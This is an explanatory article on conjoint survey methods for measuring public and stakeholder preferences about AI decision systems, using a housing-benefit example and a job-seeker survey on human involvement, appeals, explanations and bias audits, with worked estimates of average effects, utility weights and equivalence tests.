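# Conjoint analysis of stakeholder preferences about AI design, and its limits for continuous factors

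## What a conjoint survey is and what it can be asked about AI systems

In a conjoint survey, people choose between, or rate, descriptions of hypothetical things that differ in several features at once. Researchers then use the answers to estimate how much each feature affected them. Market researchers have used the method to study products since the early 1970s, and health economists and political scientists later used it to study medical treatments, election candidates and policies. Researchers now also apply it to AI and related technology. *From Prompts to Preferences* (Brauner, 2026) lists conjoint studies of care robots for older adults, workplace monitoring and the interfaces of generative AI.

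Suppose a city plans to use AI to process housing benefit claims and asks residents which of two systems they would rather have handle their own claim.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The AI alone | A caseworker, after a recommendation from the AI |
| Eligible claimants wrongly refused | 5 in 100 | 15 in 100 |
| Appeal to a person | Not available | Available |

Each row is an attribute, or factor, on which the hypothetical systems differ. The entries in a row are levels, so 5 in 100 and 15 in 100 are two levels of the error rate. Each column is a profile, a complete hypothetical system with one level for every attribute. In a forced choice, respondents must pick A or B and cannot refuse both. Researchers may also ask respondents to rate each profile, for instance from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (completely acceptable).

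A resident who picks System A gives up both the caseworker and the appeal in return for ten fewer wrongful refusals per hundred eligible claimants. If a resident picks System B and accepts the extra errors, researchers cannot tell from that one answer whether the caseworker or the appeal decided the choice. To separate the two, they need many choices from many people, with the levels combined differently each time.

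Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, ran a conjoint survey of 1,919 job seekers in the United States. Each respondent saw eight pairs of AI hiring systems and answered the question "Which system would you prefer to be evaluated by?" The systems differed in who made the decision, what share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and whether they were independently audited for bias. They also differed in whether applicants got an explanation, could ask for a human evaluation from the start, and could have a human review a rejection.

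### Why researchers do not ask about each feature separately

A simpler questionnaire would ask about each feature separately, such as whether a human should make the final decision, whether applicants should be able to appeal, and whether someone should audit the system for bias. Most people would probably say yes to all three, because they don't have to give up one feature to get another. Asking them to rate each feature's importance is of limited help, since they can give every feature the top rating.

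In the hiring survey, every good feature that Wang and colleagues tested made respondents more likely to choose a system, but by different amounts. A bias audit raised the chance by about 7 percentage points, human review after a rejection by about 16, and having a human decide with AI suggestions, rather than the AI deciding alone, by about 29. These figures are average marginal component effects, which average over everything else in the profiles. An employer who can afford only one of the three features can use these differences to choose between them, which would not be possible if the survey had shown only that respondents approved of all three.

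A pair of profiles shows how respondents make trade-offs only when each system is better than the other on some feature. When a computer draws the levels at random, some pairs contain one system that is at least as good on every feature, so respondents can choose it without giving anything up. The profiles also leave out a feature's drawbacks unless the researcher includes them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they presented appeals and reviews as having no drawbacks, whereas real ones cause delay and require effort.

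People also fill in what a single question leaves out. Someone told only that "a human decides" may picture a careful person who makes fewer mistakes and explains the outcome, and would then be approving partly of the accuracy they imagined. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014), describe the same problem in an experiment on immigration, where the researchers had changed an immigrant's face, name and country of origin together. Readers may have inferred education, language and religion from those cues, and no analysis could show which of them mattered. A conjoint table lists the error rate alongside the decision-maker and varies the two independently, so respondents don't have to guess it. They may still guess at attributes the table omits. If the city's survey leaves out waiting time, for example, residents may assume that a caseworker is slow.

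Showing respondents several attributes at once may also make them answer more frankly. A respondent who cares little about bias audits can choose the system without one and cite another attribute as the reason. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2019), in *Conjoint Survey Experiments*, cite early evidence that the design reduces the tendency to give socially acceptable answers.

### How a survey is built

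Researchers start by choosing attributes, but they have no agreed procedure for doing so. *A Step-by-Step Guide to Design, Implement, and Analyze a Discrete Choice Experiment* (Pérez-Troncoso, 2020) recommends a common approach, which is to gather a long list from earlier studies, experts and the people affected, then discard some attributes and merge others. About 70% of discrete choice experiments, the economists' version of the method, end up with three to seven attributes. Respondents shown too few attributes infer missing features from the ones they see, while those shown too many may take short cuts, such as looking at one attribute and ignoring the rest. However, Bansak and colleagues report that online respondents can handle more attributes than political scientists typically use.

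Each attribute then needs levels. In the housing-benefit survey, the decision-maker could be the AI alone, a caseworker with an AI recommendation, or a caseworker alone; wrongful refusals could be 5, 10 or 15 in 100; and an appeal could be available or not. This gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible profiles, which form 18 × 17 / 2 = 153 different pairs. Adding attributes increases these numbers quickly. The hiring survey, with two attributes at three levels and four at two, had 144 possible profiles and 10,296 pairs.

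A full factorial design uses every combination. A fractional design uses a chosen subset, and the saving has a price that a small case makes plain. Keep only two levels of each attribute in the benefit example: the AI alone or the caseworker with a recommendation, 5 or 15 refusals, appeal or no appeal. That gives eight profiles. A researcher might show just these four:

- the AI alone, 5 refusals, appeal
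- the AI alone, 15 refusals, no appeal
- the caseworker, 5 refusals, no appeal
- the caseworker, 15 refusals, appeal

The set looks well balanced. Each level appears twice, and any two levels of different attributes meet exactly once. To value the appeal, the researcher adds up the ratings of the two profiles that have it and subtracts the ratings of the two that lack it:

(AI, 5 + caseworker, 15) − (AI, 15 + caseworker, 5)

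But the same four numbers can be regrouped:

(AI, 5 − AI, 15) − (caseworker, 5 − caseworker, 15)

This is the extra harm that errors do to the AI's rating compared with the caseworker's. If residents resent a machine's mistakes more than a person's, the appeal will look valuable even when nobody cares about appeals. The estimate is valid only if the attributes add up with no such interaction, and the four profiles offer no way to test whether they do. Louviere, Flynn and Carson (2010), in *Discrete Choice Experiments Are Not Conjoint Analysis*, object that the vast majority of published conjoint applications relied on plans with this defect.

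Using a larger fraction of the possible combinations can keep interactions that seem plausible separate from the main effects. Sauer, Auspurg and Hinz (2020), in *Designing Multi-Factorial Survey Experiments*, studied how fair people find the earnings of fictitious employees described by eight attributes. There were 48,000 possible combinations. A computer search picked 240 in which the attributes were nearly uncorrelated and the levels about equally frequent. The researchers split these into twelve decks of twenty and gave each respondent one deck. They also excluded absurd cases, such as a medical doctor without a university degree.

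The alternative is to have a computer draw the level of every attribute at random for every profile. Hainmueller and colleagues argued for this method, which works even with very large numbers of combinations. In a survey about candidates for the American presidency, Bansak and colleagues counted 233,280 possible profiles and showed only 15,090. That was too few to measure support for every possible candidate, but the method does not require it. To find the effect of one attribute, such as the appeal in the benefit example, a researcher compares all the profiles that included an appeal with all those that did not. Because the levels were drawn at random, the two groups have much the same mix of decision-makers and error rates, so the difference in how often respondents chose them is due to the appeal.

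Because the levels vary independently, a researcher can also test whether the value of one feature depends on the level of another. Wang and colleagues asked whether applicants value an appeal more when the system errs more often. They found that applicants did not, at least between error rates of 10% and 30%.

Researchers can draw traits at random without making them all equally likely. Bansak and colleagues made some traits more common so that the candidates resembled the politicians then expected to run. Researchers can also exclude impossible combinations, but then they can't learn anything about those combinations without further assumptions.

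Each respondent usually answers several tasks, because adding a pair costs far less than recruiting another person. Bansak and colleagues used fifteen pairs per respondent and cite tests on two online panels in which response quality held up for as many as thirty pairs. Pooling the answers assumes that earlier pairs do not affect how people answer later ones. A resident may judge a system with 10 wrongful refusals more harshly after seeing one with 5 than after seeing one with 15. Researchers can check for such effects by comparing answers to first tasks with answers to later ones. In the hiring survey, controlling for position changed no estimate by more than 0.3 percentage points.

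How respondents are asked to evaluate the profiles also matters. A forced choice may make them think harder about what they would give up, but it hides total rejection, because a resident who finds both systems intolerable still has to pick one. Ratings can show this rejection, so many researchers collect both choices and ratings. In the hiring survey, choices and ratings produced similar rankings of the features.

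### Four kinds of attribute

The attributes of an AI system are not all of one kind, and the differences govern what a survey can recover.

A binary attribute has two levels, such as the presence or absence of an appeal, and one comparison is enough to estimate its average effect. An unordered attribute has several levels with no natural ranking. For example, the supplier of the benefit system might be the city, a domestic company or a foreign one. The researcher estimates the effect of each level separately.

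The levels of an ordered attribute have a direction but no fixed spacing. For example, the city could give claimants no explanation, a general statement of its rules, or an account of their own case. Each level offers more than the last, but nobody knows beforehand whether the steps are equally large. The direction can also be uncertain. Wang and colleagues tried two orderings of the decision-maker levels in the hiring survey, and neither fitted better than treating the levels as unordered, even though they seem to run from less human control to more. Most of the gain came from involving a human at all, since letting a human decide among the applicants who passed an AI screening added about 26 percentage points, compared with 29 for a human who decided with AI suggestions.

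A continuous factor can take any value in a range. Examples are error rates, waiting times, running costs and the gap between the refusal rates of two groups. Engineers adjust these quantities and regulators cap them, but they fit the conjoint method least well. Hainmueller and colleagues' formal account gives every attribute a finite list of levels, so a continuous factor can enter only as a few sampled values. Wang and colleagues showed respondents wrongful rejection rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, and Sauer and colleagues showed ten salaries between 500 and 15,000 euros. To infer how respondents would judge a rate of 7% or 40%, the researcher has to assume a shape for the curve relating the rate to their preferences.

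### Who answers

Stakeholders in an AI system include the people it makes decisions about, the observers and voters for whom it is a public institution, the operators who work with it, and the developers who build it. Researchers can show all of them the same profiles and change only the question. Claimants can say which system should handle their claims, voters which one the city should buy, caseworkers which one they could tolerate working with, and developers which one should get the next year's effort.

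Different stakeholders may give different answers. A caseworker may value a system that takes over routine refusals, while a claimant may see only the loss of a person to talk to. Wang and colleagues chose job seekers for this reason. They note that the main conjoint evidence on human and algorithmic decision-makers had come from third parties judging decisions about other people, and that the people affected by a decision react differently from onlookers.

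### Three traditions

The name comes from conjoint measurement, a mathematical theory that the economist Gérard Debreu published in 1960 and that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey reached independently in 1964. The theory sets out the conditions under which each part of a combination can be given a number so that the sums reproduce a person's ranking of the combinations. In the benefit example, one condition is that a resident who ranks 5 wrongful refusals above 15 when the AI decides must also do so when a caseworker decides, all else being equal. Paul Green and Vithala Rao brought the approach into marketing in 1971, and their successors soon loosened it by using ratings instead of full rankings and showing people only a fraction of the possible combinations. They had reason to, since people's rankings generally break at least one of the conditions and the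 theory does not account for error, as Louviere and colleagues point out.

Sociologists developed the factorial survey separately in the 1970s, with Peter Rossi and Guillermina Jasso among the pioneers. Respondents judge descriptions of cases, often called vignettes, usually one at a time and in running text. In the earnings study, they rated each salary from −5 (unfairly low) to +5 (unfairly high). The evidence on whether prose or tables work better is mixed. Sauer and colleagues found no difference among 408 university students, while Bansak and colleagues cite a comparison with real votes on Swiss citizenship in which text vignettes gave weaker effects than tables. The findings may differ partly because students are practised readers.

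Economists and health researchers use the term "discrete choice experiment." The method builds on the work of the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who wrote about paired comparisons in 1927, and the economist Daniel McFadden, who extended the idea to choices among many options in the 1970s. The analysis uses a random utility model, in which each option's utility consists of its weighted attributes plus random noise, and people choose the option with the highest utility. Louviere and colleagues argue that "choice-based conjoint" is a misleading name for these experiments because random utility theory explains how people behave and conjoint measurement does not. Most users of the method disregard this distinction. Brauner, for example, treats the two terms as synonyms, and respondents could not tell from the table on the screen which tradition it came from.

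Political scientists now use a version that dates from a 2014 paper by Hainmueller and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues followed it. It keeps the paired profiles of the choice experiment but assigns the levels at random and analyses the answers as the results of an ordinary randomised experiment. It requires no theory of how people decide, so the estimated effects hold whether residents weigh every row, look only at the error rate, or settle for the first system that seems good enough. Economists make the stronger assumption that choices follow utility, because it lets them calculate how much of one attribute a person would give up for more of another.

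## What the estimates mean, and when they give an exchange rate

Political scientists and economists both start from the profiles people saw and the ones they picked. To see what each group learns from these data, suppose the city in the benefit example varies only two attributes: who decides (the AI alone, or a caseworker who sees the AI's recommendation) and how many eligible claimants in 100 the system wrongly refuses (5 or 15). These attributes give four possible systems, which form six pairs, and the city shows each pair to 90 residents.

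| First system | Second system | Chose the first | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker, 5 refusals | AI, 15 refusals | 80 | 10 |
| Caseworker, 5 refusals | Caseworker, 15 refusals | 72 | 18 |
| AI, 5 refusals | AI, 15 refusals | 72 | 18 |
| Caseworker, 5 refusals | AI, 5 refusals | 60 | 30 |
| Caseworker, 15 refusals | AI, 15 refusals | 60 | 30 |
| AI, 5 refusals | Caseworker, 15 refusals | 60 | 30 |

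### Marginal means and average effects

A marginal mean is the share of profiles with a given level that respondents chose:

marginal mean of level a = E[Y | the profile has level a]

Y is 1 if the respondent picked the profile and 0 if not, and E stands for an average. Each of the two caseworker systems appears in three pairs, so residents saw a caseworker system 540 times. They picked the version with 5 refusals 212 times (80 + 72 + 60) and the version with 15 refusals 108 times (18 + 60 + 30), for a total of 320. The marginal mean for the caseworker is therefore 320/540, or 59.3%. For the AI alone it is 220/540, or 40.7%. Since residents pick one of the two systems in every pair, a level that makes no difference has a marginal mean of 50%.

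The average marginal component effect, or AMCE, which Hainmueller and colleagues introduced in 2014, compares two levels of the same attribute:

AMCE of a relative to b = E[Y(a, rest) − Y(b, rest)]

Here Y(a, rest) records whether a respondent would choose a profile with level a and a given set of other attributes, and Y(b, rest) records whether the same respondent would choose it with level b instead. The average runs over respondents, the other attributes and the competing profiles, so it depends on how often each of those appears. No respondent faces the same choice with both levels, but when a computer draws the levels at random, the AMCE is the difference between two marginal means. For the caseworker, it is (320 − 220)/540, or 18.5 percentage points. For 5 refusals rather than 15, it is (374 − 166)/540, or 38.5 points.

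With more attributes, researchers usually get these numbers from a linear regression of the choice on indicators for each level. In *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) prove that with independent randomisation this regression recovers the AMCE even when attributes interact, so researchers don't have to assume that effects add up. They do have to assume that the order of the profiles doesn't change the answers, and to account for the correlation between each person's answers when they calculate the margin of error.

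The AMCE of 18.5 points is smaller than the margin by which caseworkers beat the AI head to head. In the four pairs that set a caseworker against the AI alone, residents chose the caseworker 230 times out of 360, or 64% to 36%, a margin of 28 points. The AMCE is smaller because it also includes the two pairs in which both systems have the same decision-maker, so that attribute can't favor either one.

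An AMCE also depends on the reference level, which can mislead researchers comparing groups. Suppose claimants and council staff both choose systems run by a caseworker 60% of the time, but claimants choose the AI alone 40% of the time and staff only 30%, with a third kind of decision-maker making up the difference. Relative to the AI alone, a caseworker's effect is 20 points among claimants and 30 among staff, so staff seem keener on caseworkers. But the marginal means show that the groups differ in their view of the AI.

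### The random utility model

An economist would treat the same table as evidence about the weights in residents' heads. The random utility model, in which people choose the option with the highest utility, takes this form here:

utility = (w₁ × caseworker) − (w₂ × refusals) + noise

"Caseworker" is 1 if a caseworker decides and 0 if the AI does, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights. The noise covers whatever the attributes leave out, such as a passing mood or a misread line. If it follows a particular bell-shaped distribution, the Gumbel, the result is the logit model, in which the probability of choosing A over B is

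P = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

where V is the utility without the noise. Put another way, the odds of choosing A are e^(V_A − V_B), so each advantage multiplies the odds by a fixed factor.

The invented table follows this rule exactly. When the refusals are equal, a caseworker wins 60 to 30, or 2 to 1, so w₁ is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. When the decision-maker is the same, the system with ten fewer refusals wins 4 to 1, so ten refusals have a weight of about 1.39, or 0.139 each if every refusal counts equally. A system with both advantages should win 8 to 1, and in the table it wins 80 to 10. When the advantages conflict, as in the last row, the odds are 4 divided by 2, or 2 to 1, and the AI with fewer refusals wins 60 to 30.

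The exchange rate is the ratio of the two weights. It gives the change in one attribute that would offset the effect on utility of a change in the other. Here it is 0.69/0.139, or about 5, so a resident would accept five more wrongful refusals per hundred eligible claimants to have a caseworker. A caseworker system with 10 wrongful refusals per hundred should therefore have the same utility as an AI system with 5. No resident saw a system with 10, so this prediction assumes that utility falls in a straight line between 5 and 15.

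That straight line is one of several assumptions. Acharya, Hainmueller and Xu (2026), in *Learning Preferences from Conjoint Data*, regard the exact shape of the noise as minor, since common alternatives give nearly the same results. They consider additive utility the restrictive assumption, because it requires that a strength on one attribute can always make up for a weakness on another. A resident who rejects any system without a caseworker, however accurate, breaks this assumption and has no exchange rate to estimate, but the software will still report one. Ham, Imai and Janson (2022), in *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis*, note that a correct specification is hard to find when there are many factors and many possible interactions.

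Acharya and colleagues suggest checking the utility model by comparing the average effect calculated from its weights with the AMCE. The two should be equal if the model is right. In their reanalysis of a survey about political candidates, the two sets of numbers were almost identical. This supports the arithmetic but is weak evidence that utility is additive. Fitting an ordinary logit means choosing weights that make the predicted number of choices for each level match the observed number, so the averages will agree closely even if the model has missed an important interaction.

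### When a ratio of average effects is an exchange rate

Readers of a conjoint study often divide one AMCE by another to get an exchange rate. If a caseworker adds 18.5 points and ten fewer refusals add 38.5, the ratio suggests that a caseworker is worth 4.8 fewer refusals. The true figure in the invented table is 5, so dividing works well here.

In a logit model, a small increase in an attribute with weight w changes the probability of a choice by w × P(1 − P) per unit. The factor P(1 − P) is largest when the choice is close, but it is the same for every attribute in a given pair, so dividing one effect by another cancels it and leaves the ratio of the weights. *Embedding Foundation Model Predictions in Discrete-Choice Models with Structural Guarantees* (2026) sets out this result formally. If everyone has the same weights, the factor also cancels when the effects are averaged over pairs.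 The invented survey gives 4.8 rather than 5 only because its levels differ by ten refusals, which is not a small step.

The shortcut fails when preferences are very strong. Suppose the error rate matters so much that residents always choose the lower one, and they consider the caseworker only to break ties, still by 2 to 1. The AMCEs become 66.7 points for the refusals and 11.1 for the caseworker, a ratio of 6. If the weight on refusals then doubles, the ratio stays at 6, because residents already choose the lower rate in every pair where the two rates differ.

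The shortcut also misleads when people disagree. For example, respondents might choose between systems that differ in accuracy and in fairness between groups, each measured on a scale of equal units. If half give accuracy a weight of 4 and fairness a weight of 1, and the other half do the reverse, the average weight is 2.5 for both attributes, so the ratio of the averages is 1. But the individual ratios of accuracy to fairness are 4 and 0.25, and their average is 2.125. Acharya and colleagues state the general rule that when preferences vary, the ratio of average weights differs from the average of individual ratios.

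Although 2.125 is based on real people's trade-offs, it is not a better summary, because the decision it supports depends on which attribute the analyst puts in the denominator. The ratio of fairness to accuracy also averages 2.125 for the same respondents. Suppose the developers can gain two units of accuracy by giving up one unit of fairness. They should do so if a unit of accuracy is worth 2.125 units of fairness, but not if a unit of fairness is worth 2.125 units of accuracy.

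The ratio of average weights does not have this defect, and it is useful because it gives the change that would leave the group's average utility where it was. At a ratio of 1, the developers should make the trade, because half of the respondents gain 7 units of utility and the other half lose 2. But no respondent has an exchange rate of 1, and the trade leaves half the group worse off. For a decision like this one, the developers need to see the results for each half as well as the average.

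Even the ratio of averages depends on how consistently people answer. A logit can only measure weights relative to the noise in people's answers, so someone who answers twice as consistently appears to have weights twice as large. If the fairness camp answered twice as consistently, its estimated weights would double to 2 and 8, and the ratio of averages would drop from 1 to 0.67, even though nobody's trade-off had changed.

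To find individual exchange rates, a researcher has to estimate several weights for the same person. Eight or ten choices are rarely enough for that, so most methods also use other respondents' choices. Acharya and colleagues train a neural network to predict a full set of weights from a respondent's recorded characteristics, such as age, education and party, and then use those weights in an ordinary logit. The weights describe the average preference of people who share those characteristics, so they understate how much individuals differ.

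They applied the method to an experiment by Graham and Svolik, in which 1,605 Americans chose between candidates who differed in party, policy and respect for democratic rules. They estimated that voters would give up 93% of the benefit of having a candidate from their own party to avoid one who would prosecute journalists. The figure was 105% for liberals and 70% for conservatives. Yet the average weights in the same analysis were −0.80 for prosecuting journalists and 0.66 for a shared party, a ratio of 121%. Party loyalty narrowly outweighs the threat to the press at 93%, but not at 121%. The two figures come from different stages of the estimation, so averaging may not explain the whole gap, but a reader who saw only one would get a firmer answer than the data support.

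Individual ratios are also unstable, because they can become extremely large when someone gives almost no weight to the attribute in the denominator. By default, the software for this method trims the most extreme 1% at each end, according to *Estimands*, a chapter in its guide. The chapter also gives a rule of thumb for estimating individual exchange rates: at least ten tasks per respondent, at least 5,000 respondents, and personal characteristics that explain at least 55% of the variation in preferences. The democracy experiment had enough tasks but too few respondents. The hiring survey by Wang and colleagues had too few of both, with 1,919 respondents and eight tasks each. Population ratios have much looser requirements, and almost any forced-choice survey can supply them.

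A survey about income tax gives an example of a population ratio. Ballard-Rosa and colleagues had 2,000 Americans choose between plans that set a rate for each of six income brackets. In the reanalysis by Acharya and colleagues, one extra percentage point on the lowest incomes reduced the log-odds of choosing a plan by 0.043, while one extra point on the highest raised them by 0.011. A plan that raised the bottom rate by one point would therefore need about four more points at the top to keep its average support. The weights here are slopes per percentage point, and a developer would want the same form for an error rate or a waiting time. This form assumes that each extra point in a bracket matters as much as the last.

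### Majorities and strong feelings

Disagreement among respondents makes the AMCE hard to interpret even when it isn't used to calculate an exchange rate. In *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) object that political scientists often take a positive AMCE to mean that most voters prefer the feature, when most may prefer candidates without it. In their example, which Imai (2020) reproduces in *Discussion*, five voters rank four candidates.

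| Rank | Voters 1, 2 and 3 | Voters 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Republican man | Democratic woman |
| 2 | Republican woman | Republican woman |
| 3 | Democratic man | Democratic man |
| 4 | Democratic woman | Republican man |

Voters 1, 2 and 3 prefer a man to a woman of the same party, but they care more about party than gender and will vote for a Republican woman over a Democratic man. Voters 4 and 5 care more about gender and always prefer a woman to a man. If the four candidates, a man and a woman from each party, all face each other once, the five voters cast 30 votes. Women receive 16 and men 14, so the AMCE of being a man is (14 − 16)/30, or −1/15. The AMCE is negative even though most voters prefer men of the same party and men win three of the four contests between a man and a woman.

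The average marginal component effect (AMCE) combines the direction of people's preferences with their intensity, so two voters with strong feelings about a candidate's gender can outweigh three with mild feelings the other way.

Bansak and colleagues replied that an average effect should behave this way. In an election survey, the AMCE is the effect of a feature on a candidate's expected share of the vote, however voters' preferences are structured. In the example, women do get more votes. A large majority can also prefer a feature that has almost no effect on their choices. Nearly all claimants might prefer a decision letter in larger type, but hardly any would choose a benefit system for that reason. The share who prefer large type would then be close to 100% and its AMCE close to zero, and the AMCE would be more informative for the city.

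Imai concluded that both sides' claims were true and that they disagreed only on which quantity was useful. For AI systems, the useful quantity depends on how the results will be used. If claimants can each pick the system that handles their case, the city needs to forecast the share who will choose each system, and the AMCE suits that purpose. If residents will vote on a single system for everyone, the city needs to know which system would win a majority, and relying on the AMCE may lead it to pick one that would lose.

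Ganter (2021), in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, goes further and argues that the AMCE is the wrong quantity for describing preferences. It measures how a feature affects selection from a particular set of alternatives, so it reflects both what people want and which alternatives they are shown. In the invented table, for example, residents' 28-point margin for caseworkers shrank to 18.5 points because some pairs had the same decision-maker on both sides.

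The number of levels matters for the same reason. Ganter proves that when levels are drawn independently and equally often, an AMCE can't exceed 1 − 1/L, where L is the attribute's number of levels. The limit is 50 percentage points for two levels, 67 for three and 90 for ten. The hiring survey gave the decision-maker three levels and the bias audit two, so the decision-maker's AMCE had a higher limit, which can make that attribute look more important. The limit matters little when effects are far below it, like the 7 points Wang and colleagues found for an audit, but it can distort a comparison between features that nearly decide the choice.

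Ganter's alternative, the average component preference, uses only pairs in which the two profiles have different levels of the attribute. It averages how far each comparison departs from an even split. In the benefit example, the caseworker's 64% would count as 14 points above an even split. The measure still reflects how strongly people hold their preferences, because a resident who cares more about refusals will often choose against a mild preference for caseworkers. It therefore does not settle the complaint about majorities.

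Ganter also reviewed 61 articles that used forced-choice conjoint surveys in six political science journals. In all of them, the researchers were at least partly interested in people's preferences, not just in how a feature affects who gets selected. Yet 59 of the 61 reported AMCEs or figures derived from them. Much of the published evidence therefore addresses a slightly different question from the one the researchers asked. Treger (2025), in *Changing the lens*, adds that results depend on whether the researcher analyses choices or ratings, while many studies report only choices.

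In a utility model, the sign of a person's weight on an attribute gives the direction of their preference, and its size gives the intensity. In a candidate survey by Saha and Weeks, gender had an average effect near zero. Acharya and colleagues estimate that 83% of respondents nevertheless preferred a woman, other things being equal, but that gender accounted for only about 3% of the variation in their utility. Empathy also had an average effect near zero, but in this case respondents were almost evenly split, with 49% favouring an empathetic candidate and 51% not. Democrats were mostly on one side and Republicans on the other.

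The 83% estimate warrants some caution. Each respondent judged only three pairs, and the software guide recommends at least five for estimates of this kind. Bansak and colleagues consider it practically impossible for a conjoint survey of ordinary size to recover the share of people who prefer a feature. The network makes up for the few answers per person by predicting preferences from personal characteristics, so the share is only as accurate as those predictions. A researcher who mainly wants to know how many people prefer a caseworker, all else equal, would do better to ask them directly.

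### Interactions

An interaction exists when the effect of one thing depends on another. Imai distinguishes interactions between two attributes, as when an AI's errors bother people more than a caseworker's, from interactions between an attribute and the respondent, as when empathy attracts Democrats and repels Republicans. Without either kind, he points out, the AMCE would not depend on the mix of profiles, and his colleagues' disagreement would not have arisen.

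An AMCE is still a correct average when attributes interact, but it may combine very different effects. Suppose a caseworker makes a system 20 points more popular when there is no appeal and 20 points less popular when there is one, perhaps because residents then see the caseworker as a needless delay. If half the profiles include an appeal, the caseworker's AMCE is zero, and a reader might wrongly conclude that nobody cares who decides.

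Ham and colleagues designed a test for this situation. It redraws the levels of one attribute many times, leaves the rest of the data unchanged, and checks whether the real levels predict the choices better than the redrawn ones. Any measure of prediction works, including one from a machine-learning model that can detect interactions the researchers didn't anticipate. The test can show that the attribute affects some choices, but not how much or in which direction.

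Estimating particular interactions is harder. Six attributes form 15 pairs, most pairs have several combinations of levels, and each combination appears in only a fraction of the profiles. *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments* (2025) compares several methods for the task and names low statistical power as a common obstacle. A survey large enough to measure every main effect well may therefore miss an interaction that matters.

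Some interactions exist only on one scale. In the invented table, an AI with 15 refusals would win half the time against an identical system. Replacing the AI with a caseworker raises that share to 67%, a gain of 17 points. Against the same competitor, the same change to a system with 5 refusals raises its share from 80% to 89%, a gain of only 9 points. It looks as if residents care less about having a caseworker once the system is accurate.

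Yet the model behind the table has no interaction. Adding a caseworker doubles the odds of winning at both error rates, from 1 to 1 to 2 to 1 in one case and from 4 to 1 to 8 to 1 in the other. The gain in percentage points is smaller in the second case because a system that already wins 80% of the time has little room to improve. The difference in gains also depends on the opponent. Averaged over all the opponents in the table, a caseworker adds 18.5 points at either error rate, and the apparent interaction disappears.

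Which scale to use depends on the purpose. If the city wants to forecast how many residents would choose a new system over the present one, the forecast should include the smaller gain of 9 points. If it wants to know whether accuracy changes how residents feel about caseworkers, it should look at the utility weights, which have not changed. An interaction is certain to show on both scales only if preferences reverse, for example if residents preferred a caseworker at 15 refusals and the AI alone at 5.

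If there is an interaction in the weights themselves, no single exchange rate exists. Suppose each wrongful refusal per hundred has a weight of 0.2 when the AI decides and 0.1 when a caseworker does, and each day of waiting has a weight of 0.05. Residents would then wait four days to avoid one more wrongful refusal per hundred if the AI decides, but only two if a caseworker does. An analyst who leaves out the interaction might report about three days, which is wrong for both systems.

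## Preferences about who decides, appeals, explanations and rules

Conjoint surveys work best for features with distinct options, such as whether an AI system decides alone or whether a rejected applicant can ask a person to review the decision. Researchers can show every option that matters, but they have to word each one so that everyone understands it the same way, and surveys about AI vary in how clearly they are worded.

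### What job seekers want from a hiring system

The most detailed evidence on who should decide comes from the hiring survey by Wang and colleagues. The table shows how much each change to a system raised the chance that a job seeker would choose it.

| Change | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| From "AI decides alone" to "AI suggests, human decides" | 28.7 |
| From "AI decides alone" to "AI screens applicants first, human decides" | 25.7 |
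| Adding a human review after a rejection (the appeal) | 15.6 |
| Adding the option of a human evaluation from the start (the opt-out) | 12.9 |
| Adding a "meaningful explanation" | 12.8 |
| Adding an independent bias audit | 6.8 |
| Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 |

Taken together, the two arrangements with a human had an effect of 27.2 points. Job seekers responded about as strongly to a human role as to a system that spares 20 more qualified applicants in every hundred. The two effects differed by 1.3 points (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 3.3). This compares two particular changes on the same scale, and Wang and colleagues warn that it is not an exchange rate.

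The audit came last, perhaps because it checks results for whole groups and gives a rejected applicant nothing to use. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have certain hiring tools audited for bias and to tell applicants how to request an alternative process, but the city's rules don't require employers to offer one. The survey suggests that applicants would value that alternative about twice as much as the audit. It can't show which would protect them better, and an audit that corrects a biased system may help many people who would never have appealed.

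### Whether an appeal is worth more when the system errs more

People might want an appeal because it can reverse a mistake, or because a hearing shows them respect whatever the outcome. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judged a procedure fairer if they had a say, even when they spoke too late to change the decision.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. A qualified applicant is three times as likely to need an appeal if the system wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants rather than 10%, so someone who wants an appeal only to correct mistakes should value it about three times as much at the higher rate. In the survey, the appeal was worth 15 points at an error rate of 10%, and its estimated value rose by only 0.1 points between 10% and 30%.

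That change is not statistically significant, but this alone proves little. A significance test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that nothing changed, and data from small surveys rarely do. With 100 respondents instead of 1,919, the same estimate would have had a margin of error of about nine points either way. It would still have been "not significant", even though the value of an appeal might have risen by more than half.

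An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the change is large unless the data contradict it. Before looking at the results, researchers set a bound, the largest change they would still consider negligible. Wang and colleagues chose 5 percentage points. They then ran two one-sided tests, one to rule out a rise of 5 points or more and one to rule out a fall that large, each with a 5% risk of error. A feature passes both tests when its 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5.

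| Feature | Change in value as errors rise from 10% to 30% | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal | +0.1 | −2.0 to 2.2 |
| Opt-out | +0.5 | −1.6 to 2.6 |
| Explanation | +1.0 | −1.1 to 3.0 |
| Bias audit | +1.2 | −0.9 to 3.2 |

All four features passed. Human involvement did not, because its estimated value fell somewhat at the highest error rate.

A bound of 5 points is a looser standard for a weak feature than for a strong one. It is a third of the appeal's value but three quarters of the audit's, which was 6.6 points at the lowest error rate. The audit's interval includes a gain of 3.2 points, about half its value. The evidence that the value is steady is therefore much stronger for the appeal and the opt-out, which also passed a stricter bound of 3 points.

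Respondents preferred AI that only makes suggestions to AI that screens applicants first, but only by 3 points, and the gap barely changed as errors became more common. With suggestions, a human can see every application, including those the AI would reject, whereas people rejected in screening never reach a human. These results are further evidence against the idea that applicants mainly want mistakes corrected.

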